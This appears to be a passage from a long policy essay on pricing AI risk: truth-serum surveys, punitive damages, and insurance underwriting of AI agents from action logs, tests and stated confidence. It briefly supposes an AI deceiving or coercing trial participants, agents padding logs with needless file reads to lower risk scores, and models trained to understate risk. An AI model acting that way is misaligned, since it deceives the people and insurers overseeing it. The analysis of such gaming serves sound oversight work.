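Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking people which names and terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. In the first experiment, 133 people saw 72 items. Some could earn 10 cents for each item they claimed to recognise, and some knew that the third of participants with the highest truth scores would win $25 each. People claimed to recognise 20% of the invented items with neither incentive, 42% with only the 10-cent payments, and 14% with the truth serum, whether or not they could also earn the 10-cent payments.

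The second experiment had 117 participants. The payment for claiming to recognize an item was 25 cents, and people saw their truth payments as they went along. This payment raised false recognition from 24% to 55% without the truth serum, but only from 13% to 16% with it. In another experiment, people who had signed an oath to tell the truth still claimed to recognize 52% of the invented items when they were paid to exaggerate, compared with 21% for a group under the truth serum.

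These are large effects, but Weaver and Prelec had set the payments so that honesty paid better than exaggeration. In the first experiment, claiming every item would have earned a typical participant an extra $4.17, less than the $8.33 expected value of a one-in-three chance of $25. The results support Trout's claim that large enough payments can overcome a conflict of interest. They don't show whether a government could find the right amount for a company that knows its own stake better than the government does.

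Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, found a weaker effect. They asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Tails made up 43% of reports in the group without the truth serum and 47% in the group with it, compared with the roughly 50% expected from honest reports. In a similar experiment with dice, the truth serum reduced cheating, but the reports remained far from honest.

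The scoring formula may have had little to do with the coin result. People can't learn anything about other people's flips from their own flip of a fair coin, so someone who expected everyone else to be honest would expect heads and tails to score the same. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the mere threat of an algorithm that measures honesty may have been enough to produce the result. They also note that all their participants gained from the same kind of lie, and that no one had yet tested the method on people with opposing interests. Trout's panel would include people with opposing interests if developers wanted low fees for themselves and high fees for their rivals.

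Both teams told participants that honesty would pay but did not explain the formula. A government could hardly keep the formula secret from companies whose fees depended on it. *Belief Elicitation* examined the last section's method of paying in chances to win a prize. When participants received clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of their reports were false, and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. Developers could hire specialists to study the formula, which might reduce honest confusion but would also help them find any profitable lie.

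### Honest experts can be wrong

The truth serum rewards people for saying what they believe, even when they are wrong. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, 54% of the people scored with the truth serum claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented grammatical term, and 43% claimed to recognise a *Sister Act* film that doesn't exist. Both resemble something real, so many of these people were probably sincere, and larger payments would not have corrected them.

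Experts on AI risk could share errors in the same way, because they read the same papers and rely on the same tests. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), a companion paper by Trout, argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the risks, since more cautious companies hold back. If so, a survey could set the fee too low even if every leading developer answered honestly.

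An unexpectedly common answer isn't necessarily correct either. In the example with the 1% threshold, "above 1%" earned the higher score, but 60% of respondents disagreed with it. An agency could base the fee on the majority's answer or on the one that was more common than predicted, and the scoring formula gives no reason to prefer either. The scores did carry some information on questions with known answers. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, people's total scores correlated at 0.69 with their ability to tell real items from invented ones. An agency could therefore include questions whose answers will become known, such as how many serious AI incidents will occur next year, and give more weight to experts who do well on them. But skill at forecasting ordinary incidents may not carry over to a disaster that has never happened, and there is no record of such disasters to check it against.

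### Charging for near misses in court

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil works out how a court could add the expected cost of a catastrophe to the damages for a smaller accident, as in the $50 million example earlier. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking a dangerous drug, causing a hundred of them $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would receive $100,000 in ordinary damages and $20 million in punitive damages for the larger risk.

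Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

punitive award = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total expected loss from accidents small enough to compensate. E_P measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E_A is the average E_P across all such injuries. E_P is 1 if halving the chance of the injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it would cut that risk by only 10%. In the clinical trial, a victim whose E_P was half of E_A would receive $10 million instead of $20 million.

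The formula makes it harder for a developer to save money by preventing only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. If the developer halved the expected number of victims without reducing the risk of catastrophe, each remaining victim would receive twice as much. The developer avoids these payments only if it prevents every such accident. Weil accepts, in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that companies might try to do this without making a catastrophe much less likely.

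Rare accidents also produce very large awards. If the clinical trial had only a 1 in 10 chance of going wrong, the expected compensable loss would be $1 million instead of $10 million, and the victims would receive $20 billion in total under the formula. Weil says in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that current insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. If the court instead used the actual harm, the total would stay at $2 billion. But the developer would owe it only one time in ten, so it would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

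Trout has several objections to this plan. American courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so may violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents that are reliably linked to a catastrophe may be hard to find. Juries would produce erratic estimates and would not use all the available information, and developers might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research.

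Weil concedes that courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and that they are reluctant to let such damages greatly exceed the victim's loss. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the victim's loss. Weil thinks legislatures or state courts could change these rules. In the interview, Weil responds to the concern about erratic juries by saying that individual verdicts need not be accurate, because developers will still expect to pay roughly the right amount on average if juries are not biased in one direction.

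Weil also argues that a jury is better informed than a regulator who sets a charge in advance, because the jury has seen how the system failed. Weil's own rules limit this advantage, because the jury must estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before deployment, and may use the accident only as a clue to what the developer should have known.

The clearest advantage of Weil's plan over a compute-based fee is that a court judges a particular system. Weil doubts that a tax on AI risk would work, because models of the same size can differ greatly in safety. Under Weil's formula, a developer that made its model safer would owe less in damages. Trout's fee, however, doesn't require an accident. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) acknowledges that punitive damages fail when smaller accidents are unlikely to precede a catastrophe. Weil also accepts that liability alone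 will not fund enough safety research, because companies can use each other's discoveries without paying for them.

Using both plans together could make developers' survey answers less honest. Suppose a developer told the government that the risk was above 1%, trained the model anyway and then caused an accident. The victims could use the survey answer as evidence of recklessness. A developer that foresaw this would have a new reason to give a low answer, since avoiding that evidence could be worth far more than the $10,000 saving on the fee. The government would probably have to keep survey answers out of court.

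## The case for pricing each agent task from the agent's confidence and action record

Everyday agent work leaves a detailed record, whereas fees and court awards for catastrophes have to be set without a record of past events. When an agent repairs a database or issues a refund, the system around it can log every file it reads, command it runs and message it sends. Supporters of task-level pricing want insurers to set premiums from this log because it shows what the agent did with a particular customer's property.

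Earlier work priced the product as a whole. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* estimates the losses from a Covid-19 test using its rates of false alarms and missed infections, multiplied by the number of patients. It adds an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as insurers learn more. This method suits a classifier that does the same job for everyone, but Xu and colleagues argue that it doesn't suit agents, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a company's payment system. In their simulated market, the assets exposed to the agent average $2,000 for customers who only look things up and $250,000 for customers in financial operations.

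They therefore insure an episode, made up of one customer, one task and the trace (the log of what the agent did). The agent must also have a defined role, with a fixed type of task and limited permissions, because otherwise the insurer has no comparable past episodes to learn from. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of episodes an insurer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features in the trace, and the number of features has no limit if the agent may do anything.

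### From an action log to a price

Xu and colleagues call their method trace-economic underwriting. A program sorts each action into a class, such as read, write, execute, message, database, financial or delete. Fixed rules then rate the action on five dimensions:

- **Irreversibility:** how hard the action is to undo, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion.
- **Blast radius:** how many files, records or people the action could affect.
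- **Uncertainty:** how unsure the agent was about the action.
- **Timing:** when in the task the action came, since an early mistake can spread.
- **Attribution:** how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss.

The risk of an action is its irreversibility multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four ratings, so reading a file always scores zero. The score for the whole task, R, is 60% of the average action risk plus 40% of the average among the riskiest fifth of actions. A logistic curve turns R into a probability of failure:

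p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(aR + b))

The insurer fits a and b to a small set of tasks whose outcomes it knows. The default values, 6 and −3, give a probability of 4.7% when R is zero and 50% when R is 0.5. The rest of the calculation applies the deductible, the limit and the discount for doubtful causes.

In one worked example, an agent must fix how a program reads dates and then update a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or test something and score zero. The edit to the program scores 0.081, and the database update, which the agent runs without a trial, scores 0.621. Xu and colleagues calculate an R of 0.290 and a failure probability of 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and a loading for the worst cases brings the premium to $12,324.

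However, the example doesn't follow the formula. The riskiest fifth of ten actions is two actions, but the calculation counts only the database update. Averaging the update with the edit lowers R to about 0.18 and the probability to about 13%. The example calls for intervention when the probability passes 15%, so the agent would have needed approval under the example's calculation but not under the formula. Anyone can find this discrepancy because the rules are public, which is an advantage over a model whose pricing method is hidden.

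None of these ratings relies on the agent's own report or on another language model's judgement. An agent's stated confidence would fit naturally into the uncertainty rating, but Xu and colleagues describe this rating as only "weakly measured". Most public logs record a single attempt at each task, so the rules assign uncertainty by type of action, and a deletion gets a high rating even if the agent had good reason to be confident.

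### How the prices performed

Xu and colleagues first tested their prices on 25,000 simulated episodes. On average, a flat price for the product differed from the true expected loss by $17,700, and the trace-based price differed by $569. The flat price overcharged customers with little at stake by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and undercharged some financial customers by up to $55,000.

The simulation made the problem much easier than it would be in practice. It created each trace by adding small random errors to the task's true failure probability, so the trace nearly revealed that probability. The estimated and true probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.948.

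Real traces were much less informative. On 5,000 logs from SWE-smith, a collection of software repair tasks, the method reached an AUROC of 0.637, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success about 64% of the time. A neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls reached 0.676, and a simple model that counted the tools reached 0.658. Xu and colleagues accept the lower accuracy because a customer or claims adjuster can check their score. But the score R reached only 0.548 by itself. Fitting a and b cannot explain the increase to 0.637, because a logistic curve either preserves the order of the tasks or reverses it, so the method must have used more of the trace than R. Failure here also meant that the agent had not solved the task, which often causes no financial loss.

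An expert also reviewed suggested labels for 300 real traces and accepted 295 unchanged. This supports the labelling rules, although seeing the suggestions first may have made the expert more likely to agree. In the reviewed file, the reasoning behind the loss is marked as fully sound in 54% of cases and partly sound in the rest. The audit could not confirm the dollar amounts, which come from public incidents rather than insurance claims.

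On 1,000 real traces, the insurer's system cut tail loss, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, by 72%. It did this entirely by intervening. It sent a task for review or restricted the agent whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost of doing so, which was $80 for a typical coding task. Better pricing had no effect on tail loss, because a premium only changes who pays for a loss.

The rule intervened in 18.8% of tasks and left a tail loss of about $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers gave the same protection but intervened in 51.3% of tasks. A simple list of dangerous tools did worse on both counts, intervening in 25.7% of tasks and leaving a tail loss of about $5,000. These are calculations on finished logs rather than tests on running agents, and they assume a figure for how much loss a review prevents.

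Even with accurate probabilities, a premium formula with too little loading for the worst cases covered the insurer's claims and expenses in at most 4.5% of simulated portfolios. The heaviest loading raised this to 79.8%, but at that price only about half of the tasks were still worth insuring without intervention.

### Adding the agent's stated confidence

Suppose the insurer let the agent set its own uncertainty rating. The database update in the example had a rating of 0.40. If the agent claimed to be completely sure, the rating would drop to zero and the expected loss would fall by more than $1,100, from $6,453 to about $5,300, without anyone checking the claim.

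An insurer could make a model's stated probability of failure more reliable by recalibrating it against the model's record. It would collect earlier tasks on which the same model had stated a 1% risk and count how many failed. If 3% did, it would treat a stated 1% as 3%. Recalibration corrects a consistent bias, deliberate or not, but it can't make the model better at identifying which tasks will fail. How well models do that has to be tested separately.

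The insurer can then combine the recalibrated figure with the deployer's own record through credibility weighting. After n tasks, the record gets a weight of

Z = n ÷ (n + k)

and the recalibrated figure gets the rest. Suppose recalibration leaves a stated risk of 1% unchanged, the agent then fails 20 times in 1,000 tasks, and k is 500. The weight on the record is 1,000 ÷ 1,500, or 2/3, and the new rate is

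2/3 × 2% + 1/3 × 1% = 1.67%

The insurer should recalibrate on other customers' tasks or on earlier ones. Otherwise the same 20 failures would count twice.

The value of k is the number of tasks at which the record and the stated figure have equal weight. Actuaries calculate it by dividing the variance of a single outcome by the variance of customers' true rates around the starting estimate, so a model's stated confidence gains influence over the premium only if its past statements have been accurate. In this example, a k of 500 means that true rates typically differ from the stated ones by about 0.45 percentage points. If past statements had typically been within 0.1 points, k would be close to 10,000, and the same 20 failures would raise the rate only to 1.09%.

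Credibility weighting also limits how much a deployer gains by reporting a low failure rate. Lowering the starting figure from 1% to 0.5% halves the first premium. After the 20 failures, the premium is based on 1.5% instead of 1.67%, and after 10,000 tasks with the same failure rate the difference almost disappears. Charging the final premium at the end of the year would remove most of the early gain for a deployer that runs many tasks, but much less of it for one that runs 500 a year, because the stated figure would still have half the weight.

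### A worked case from driverless cars

In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) applies credibility weighting to 648 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars over about 116 million miles. Jang's starting estimate is the average crash rate across four cities, 5.59 per million miles. An AI insurer might start with a recalibrated self-report instead.

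| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the city's record | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a k of about 56 million miles. They are surprisingly low given Austin's 74 crashes, because Jang estimated the random variation from differences between quarters and software versions within each city, and those differences were larger than chance alone would produce. An AI insurer that assumed every failure was independent would trust a deployer's record too soon.

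Jang estimates a separate effect for each software version to allow for updates, but one version accounts for about 99% of the crashes, so we can learn little about the others from the data.

Jang also forecasts crash rates for cities where the cars have no record, giving more weight to cities with similar roads and traffic. The forecast for Boston is 1.18 crashes per million miles (95% interval 0.14 to 8.28), well below the rate in any of the four existing cities. This is probably because the published formula leaves out the effect of the software version, which multiplies the rate by about six for the main version. Including it would raise the Boston forecast to about 7, close to San Francisco's rate. An insurer that made the same omission would charge about a sixth of the right premium.

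When Jang forecast each city from the other three, borrowing from similar cities did no better than treating all cities as interchangeable, and it would take about twelve cities to detect an advantage reliably. Insurers may want to price a new AI deployment from similar ones, but they would need many deployments to know whether their idea of similarity improved the forecasts. They would also need data on actual claims, which can be much rarer than reported incidents. The cars had about 5.4 reported crashes per million miles, while an earlier study of Waymo's insurance claims found about 0.43 liability claims per million miles.

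### Charging for each action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) prices single actions before they happen. The contract names a harmless alternative to each risky action, such as recording a proposed deletion or drafting a large refund for a person to approve. The system estimates how much more loss the risky action could cause than the alternative, adds a safety margin and compares the total, called the reserve, with what remains of a fixed budget. If the remaining budget covers the reserve, the agent gets permission for that action alone, without ever holding the database password. If it doesn't, the system carries out the alternative or asks a person.

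Chen tried this with three models that had to retire a database table that looked unused but was still needed. Deleting the table required a reserve of about 6,400 units, so no model could delete it with a budget of 500. With a budget of 6,500, two OpenAI models deleted it in all five runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. Chen concludes that the price should depend on which model is used. Five runs are far too few to set a rate, but they show that two models with the same permissions can carry different risks.

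This contract also does not rely on labels that the tools supply. In one test, a command to delete a table went through a general-purpose database tool. The system reserved 230 units instead of 1,000 and let the deletion through when it classified the command by the type of tool, but blocked the deletion when it read the command itself.

### Five ways to game the contract

A deployer that pays by the action has reasons to make its actions look cheaper to insure. Chen identifies five ways to do this and gives a contract term to counter each.

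| The deployer's move | The contract's answer |
|---|---|
| Split a large action into small ones within one account | Charge on the running total |
| Choose the harmless alternative after seeing the charge | Fix the alternative in advance |
| Spread actions over several sessions, accounts or related companies | Add up everything under common control |
| Use a model whose malformed outputs fail before the system can price them | Charge a fee for each malformed output |
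| Name a more reliable model than the one in use | Fine the deployer if the insurer finds out |

Suppose a contract charges nothing for the first $100 of refunds in each account and 50% of the rest. A deployer that splits $1,000 of refunds evenly across ten accounts pays nothing. If the contract instead charges 50% of the total across all related accounts, the deployer pays $500 however it divides the refunds.

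Charging nothing for malformed outputs can reward a deployer for using an unreliable model. Agents request actions in a set format, and the system cannot carry out a request it cannot read. The failure may seem safe because no action follows, but the deployer gains from it whenever the charge it avoids is greater than the value of the completed action plus the cost of the failure.

Chen illustrates this with Kimi-K2.5, a model that produced malformed requests in all six runs of an early trial and about 36% of the time in a larger one. The average charge for a valid action was $7,131. Chen tried 48 combinations of the value of an action and the cost of a failure. In 45 of them, charging nothing for malformed requests made the deployer better off with a model that always failed. For example, if a completed action is worth $1,350 and a failure costs $500, the deployer loses about $5,780 per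 action with the reliable model and $500 with the one that always fails. A fee of about $5,280 for each malformed request removes the failing model's advantage.

The figure of 45 in 48 depends heavily on the size of the charges, which averaged about five times the actual loss from a destructive action. A deployer facing either of the losses in the example would not use the agent at all. If the charge had been $1,350, the reliable model would have broken even and the deployer would have preferred it. Charging nothing for malformed outputs is still a bad rule, but it does the most harm when the insurer overcharges for valid actions.

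For a deployer that names the wrong model, Chen proves that the smallest fine that makes honesty the best choice is

fine = gain from the false report ÷ probability of detection

If a deployer gains $50,000 from a false report and the insurer has a 10% chance of detecting it, the fine must be at least $500,000. The gain must include any premium discount as well as lower charges for each action. If different deployers could gain by naming the same model, the fine must be large enough to deter the one whose gain is largest relative to the chance of detection.

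No fine can deter a false report that the insurer has no chance of detecting. Chen leaves the insurer three options in that case: improve its checks, stop offering terms for that model, or accept that some deployers will lie.

In Chen's contract, the insurer checks the deployer's report of which model it uses by comparing the agent's failures with the number expected from that model. This works poorly for small deployments. Suppose a deployer runs 500 tasks a year and reports a model that fails once in 1,000 tasks, but uses one that fails twice as often. If the insurer imposes a fine after three failures, it catches the deployer about 8% of the time. It also fines an honest deployer about 1.4% of the time, although Chen's proof assumes that this never happens. At these rates, deterring a $50,000 gain from misreporting takes a fine of about $760,000, and an honest deployer would pay an average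 of about $11,000 a year in undeserved fines. A trustworthy record of which model handled each task would be a much better check than counting failures.

### Training a model to the premium

A developer could avoid these fines by changing the model instead of lying about it. If higher stated confidence lowers the premium, the developer can train its model to state more confidence and advertise it as cheaper to insure. The deployer then reports the model and its figures accurately, so Chen's fine for a false report does not apply.

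If the training simply lowers every stated risk, the contract can correct for it through recalibration. Suppose a model states a 0.1% risk on tasks that fail 1% of the time. The insurer would eventually learn to treat a stated 0.1% as 1%. The developer could understate risk again with a new release, so the insurer should not let each version begin with a clean record. Xu and colleagues recommend new terms after a major upgrade. The insurer could also carry over the developer's history by assuming that a new model understates its risk as much as the last one did until outcomes show otherwise.

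Training might instead make a model state the same risk for every task, and the insurer could then no longer use its confidence to choose which tasks to review. In Xu and colleagues' test, all of the reduction in tail loss came from choosing where to intervene, so this could be a serious problem even if the premium stayed accurate.

The hardest case is a model whose estimates are accurate for ordinary tasks but overconfident for tasks where failure is expensive. Suppose a deployer runs 9,990 small tasks each year, which fail 1% of the time and cost $100 per failure, and ten large ones, which fail 10% of the time and cost $100,000 per failure. The model estimates a 1% chance of failure for every task. The insurer expects 100 failures and gets about 101 on average, so the model looks almost perfectly calibrated. But its estimates imply an expected loss of only $20,000, when the actual expected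 loss is about $110,000. In about a third of years, none of the large tasks fails.

The insurer can recalibrate expensive tasks separately and combine data from many customers. With ten such customers, it would see about ten large failures a year, compared with the one implied by the model's estimates. This works if the expensive tasks are similar enough to combine and common enough across the market, but it gives little protection against errors that haven't occurred before.

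Another weakness is that a deployer that supplies the recalibration tasks can pick ones on which the model does unusually well. Chen lists this as a sixth way to game the contract and does not claim to have solved it. Chen suggests a separate set of audit tasks, fixed by the contract, but this works only if the model behaves the same way on them as it does in paid work.

Developers can also train an agent to produce a favorable action record. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, an agent could lower its risk score by reading files it doesn't need. If the agent in the database example read 90 more files and nothing else changed, the harmless actions would dilute both averages in the formula and lower the failure probability from about 13% to about 5%, even though the database update would be just as dangerous. If the second average counted only the riskiest action, as it does in the published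 example, the probability would stay at about 18%.

Still, many ways of lowering an action-based premium make the agent safer. Changing a file with a saved earlier version gets an irreversibility rating of 0.10, compared with 0.60 for a file without one. A developer that trains its agent to save a version first has earned the discount. Stating more confidence doesn't make the agent safer, so an insurer has good reason to give much more weight to actions than to statements.

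If an insurer uses stated confidence, it can also apply the refund menu described earlier, so that the deployer bears more of each loss when the agent reports high confidence. A model trained to understate its risk would then cost deployers money, giving them a reason to buy a different one.

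## The case for pricing only on what outsiders can check

An agent's action log usually comes from the deployer's own systems. Trout and colleagues propose in their 2026 blueprint that insurers rely instead on facts that someone other than the customer has established.

Trout and three other contributors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them, so the company would gain if insurers adopted the plan. Of the contributors, only Trout vouches for every claim in the plan.

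### Tests in place of past claims

Insurers usually begin with a questionnaire. Trout and colleagues object that a questionnaire gives a yes-or-no snapshot once a year, and that applicants often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, as cyber insurers have found. They would still ask how much an agent can do without approval and who manages its risks. But they would add four kinds of test:

- **Benchmarks** are standard sets of questions that allow comparisons between models. They help an insurer sort applicants but say little about one deployment.
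- **Performance evaluations** give the agent realistic tasks and count how often it fails in normal use.
- **Red teaming** means attacking the agent on purpose to find out how bad a failure can get.
- **Chaos testing** means introducing faults, such as false data from one agent, to see whether the rest of the system contains them.

The results go into a pricing formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

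The first three terms make up the expected loss. Insurers estimate severity from past incidents, including similar mistakes by human staff, and use red teaming to gauge how large the worst losses could be. They take the probability from performance evaluations until they have enough claims to calculate it. Exposure is the amount of work the agent does. The next two terms adjust for the agent's design and the industry it works in, and the last is a loading for correlated loss.

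In the refund example, the retailer reported 1 failure in 1,000 when the true rate was 2 in 1,000. Suppose that before the policy starts, the insurer has a tester put 10,000 realistic refund requests through the agent, and 20 fail. If the retailer's figure were right, the chance of 20 or more failures would be about 1 in 300. The insurer therefore discovers the false report before it signs, rather than from later claims. The result is still quite uncertain, since 20 failures are consistent with true rates from about 1.2 to 3.1 in 1,000, or expected losses from about $240,000 to $620,000. But the retailer gains nothing by lying, because its estimate no longer affects the price. The test also measures the current agent with its own safeguards, which an industry average of past claims can't do.

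The adjustment for design gives larger discounts for safeguards that work better. Prompt injection, for example, is an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. Some defences guarantee that certain attacks fail by separating the agent's instructions from the data it handles, while others look for suspicious text and can miss a clever attack. Trout and colleagues want discounts to reflect this difference. They note that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

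But an insurer could easily count a safeguard twice. Suppose a filter cuts the refund agent's failures from 4 to 2 in 1,000. A tester who runs the agent with the filter on will measure 2, so the price already reflects the filter. If the insurer then takes another 25% off for the filter, it charges for $300,000 of expected losses instead of the true $400,000. Trout and colleagues intend these adjustments for features whose effect on losses is hard to measure. They would suit a safeguard that the test doesn't cover, such as a procedure for recovering money sent to the wrong customer.

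The tests also have to match what the policy covers. Three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, so Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, at least for now. If such faults caused half of the 20 failures in the refund test, the expected loss under the policy would be $200,000, and a premium based on all 20 would be twice what it should be. The tester would have to work out the cause of each failure, perhaps by running the same request on the model without the retailer's software.

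Trout and colleagues cite American cyber insurers as evidence that careful underwriting pays. The quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) had ratios more than 20% below the market's. But this comparison ranks insurers by the result it is meant to explain, so the best quarter would beat the market even if every insurer were equally careful and some were just luckier. Trout and colleagues add that some specialists known for helping customers prevent losses report similarly low ratios, which is better evidence but covers only a few companies.

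### Keeping the evidence up to date

For now, Trout and colleagues recommend a full audit every year and new tests about every three months. A customer that failed part of an audit would have time to fix the problem before a second round. If it didn't, it would face a higher premium or lose its cover.

Frequent tests reduce the insurer's cost from a change during the policy but don't remove it. When the retailer switched models in July and its failure rate doubled, the insurer faced $200,000 of extra claims by December. If the insurer had retested in October and raised the premium, it would still have borne about $100,000 of them.

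Trout and colleagues propose that insurers later get much of their evidence from model providers and cloud companies, which already hold records of their customers' use. A provider could tell the insurer which model version the retailer runs, how many requests it sends, which tools the agent uses and whether the retailer has turned off the content filter. It could also report that an agent insured for customer support had started giving financial advice. Trout and colleagues compare this reporting to the devices that record how people drive. The records would measure exposure much better than the retailer's revenue does, because a large company may use its agent only occasionally.

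Usage data would be less helpful for estimating the probability of failure. The provider may see that the agent issued a refund without knowing that it went to the wrong customer. The provider is independent of the deployer, but it is often the model's developer, which has its own reason to make the model look cheap to insure.

### Who should choose the tester

The developer's interests are also central to a dispute about how to regulate the most advanced models. Some scholars and politicians want governments to license private organisations to check whether developers meet safety goals set by the state. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations. Connecticut has passed a law that lets the state approve up to five of them in a pilot scheme.

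Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose and pay the organisations that judge them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for a good rating, which put the agencies under pressure to be lenient. Weil expects verifiers to be lenient too, because a strict one would lose customers.

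Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers do the checking. An insurer would lose money on claims if it set the premium too low and lose the customer if it set it too high. It could hire the same experts a verifier would, but they would answer to a company that pays for their mistakes. Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation that began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, which had to pay when electrical faults burned down buildings.

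Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories, and people still trust its mark. Weil's explanation is that the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they demand serious tests. An AI system that attacks another company's network may not harm its developer or user, so they have less reason to insist on a strict tester.

Under Weil's plan, insurers would base premiums on a model's training compute, its test results and how widely the developer releases it. They would charge more when the evidence was unclear, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to evaluate. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would lead to a new assessment.

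Supporters of licensed verifiers, including the scholar Gillian Hadfield and the writer Dean Ball, respond to the conflict of interest by arguing that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier that was too lenient. Weil replies that the government would need a great deal of technical expertise to do this, and that its lack of such expertise is the reason for using private verifiers.

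But this objection applies to insurers too. Developers would choose their insurer, and the one that most underestimated the risk could offer the lowest premium. It would pay for the mistake only when claims arrived, which might take years. Weil says regulators would need only to check that insurers were solvent, not to judge which models were safe. But an insurer is solvent only if it has enough money for future claims, and a regulator can't check that without some estimate of how dangerous the models are.

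A verifier could also look for harms that an insurer has little reason to study. Suppose the earlier company, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, has a policy with a $50 million limit. The insurer's share of the $1 million expected loss is $5,000. It would not pay $200,000 for a test that might reveal the danger, but the state could make running that test a condition of the verifier's licence.

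Weil accepts that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and accept liability for false ones, and would have the government monitor the risks that premiums leave out. This makes the two plans more alike for catastrophes. For ordinary failures Weil has the better argument, because an insurer that misjudges an AI agent that handles refunds will usually find out within a year.

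### How insurers price AI cover now

Most insurers haven't adopted either plan. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in ordinary policies that didn't mention or price it. Joerg Proeve's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, in Insurance Thought Leadership, describes technology companies that buy standard professional cover with an AI clause added. Their insurers set the premium from revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, and don't test the AI system.

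Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. They pay out if, for example, a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Munich Re's *aiSelf* extends this cover to companies that use AI systems they built themselves. In Munich Re's example, a bank wants to use a model to value homes before granting mortgages. Munich Re reviews the model, then covers the bank's losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. The customer helps choose the performance measures, and the review supplies the evidence. Munich Re does not explain on its product page how the review affects the price.

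AIUC relies more on tests than most of its competitors do. According to Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, a company seeking the AIUC-1 certificate first lets an outside auditor review its agent's code, configuration and logs. AIUC then runs thousands of adversarial tests and repeats them every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories to qualify for insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe a system is, but that doesn't specify how much a given number of failed tests would raise the premium.

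Two other start-ups, Armilla and Testudo, also sell policies through Lloyd's of London. Proeve reports that Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, and that Testudo uses data on lawsuits about AI. Applicants can't edit court records, but there are still few cases, and the records leave out disputes that never reached a court.

Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, announced a policy in November 2026 for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) gives a start date of January 1, 2027. The policy covers losses when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output, among other events. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) includes an example in which an agent misreads which invoices have approval and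 pays some suppliers twice.

Cowbell scores each applicant on what it calls observability, autonomy and governance. It says observability covers how well a business can see and interrupt what its AI systems do. Autonomy includes rates of false answers and resistance to prompt injection, and governance includes written policies and red-team results. Software connectors collect some of this information directly from the customer's AI tools, but the applicant supplies the written policies and may also supply the red-team results.

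Cowbell hasn't published the weights it gives these factors, and Cowbell's *AI and Insurance* calls them proprietary. It also sells the policy on a non-admitted basis, which generally frees an insurer from filing its rates with US state regulators. Weil mentions rate filings as a reason to think insurers could disclose their risk assessments, but those filings would reveal little about policies like this one.

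Proeve has not seen any insurer show publicly how a test result predicts the number of claims, what those claims would cost and how they would add up across many customers. Insurers may have done this work privately, but until one publishes it, outsiders can't tell whether a company with better test results pays less because it is safer or because the insurer assumes it is.

### When an evaluation is a self-report at one remove

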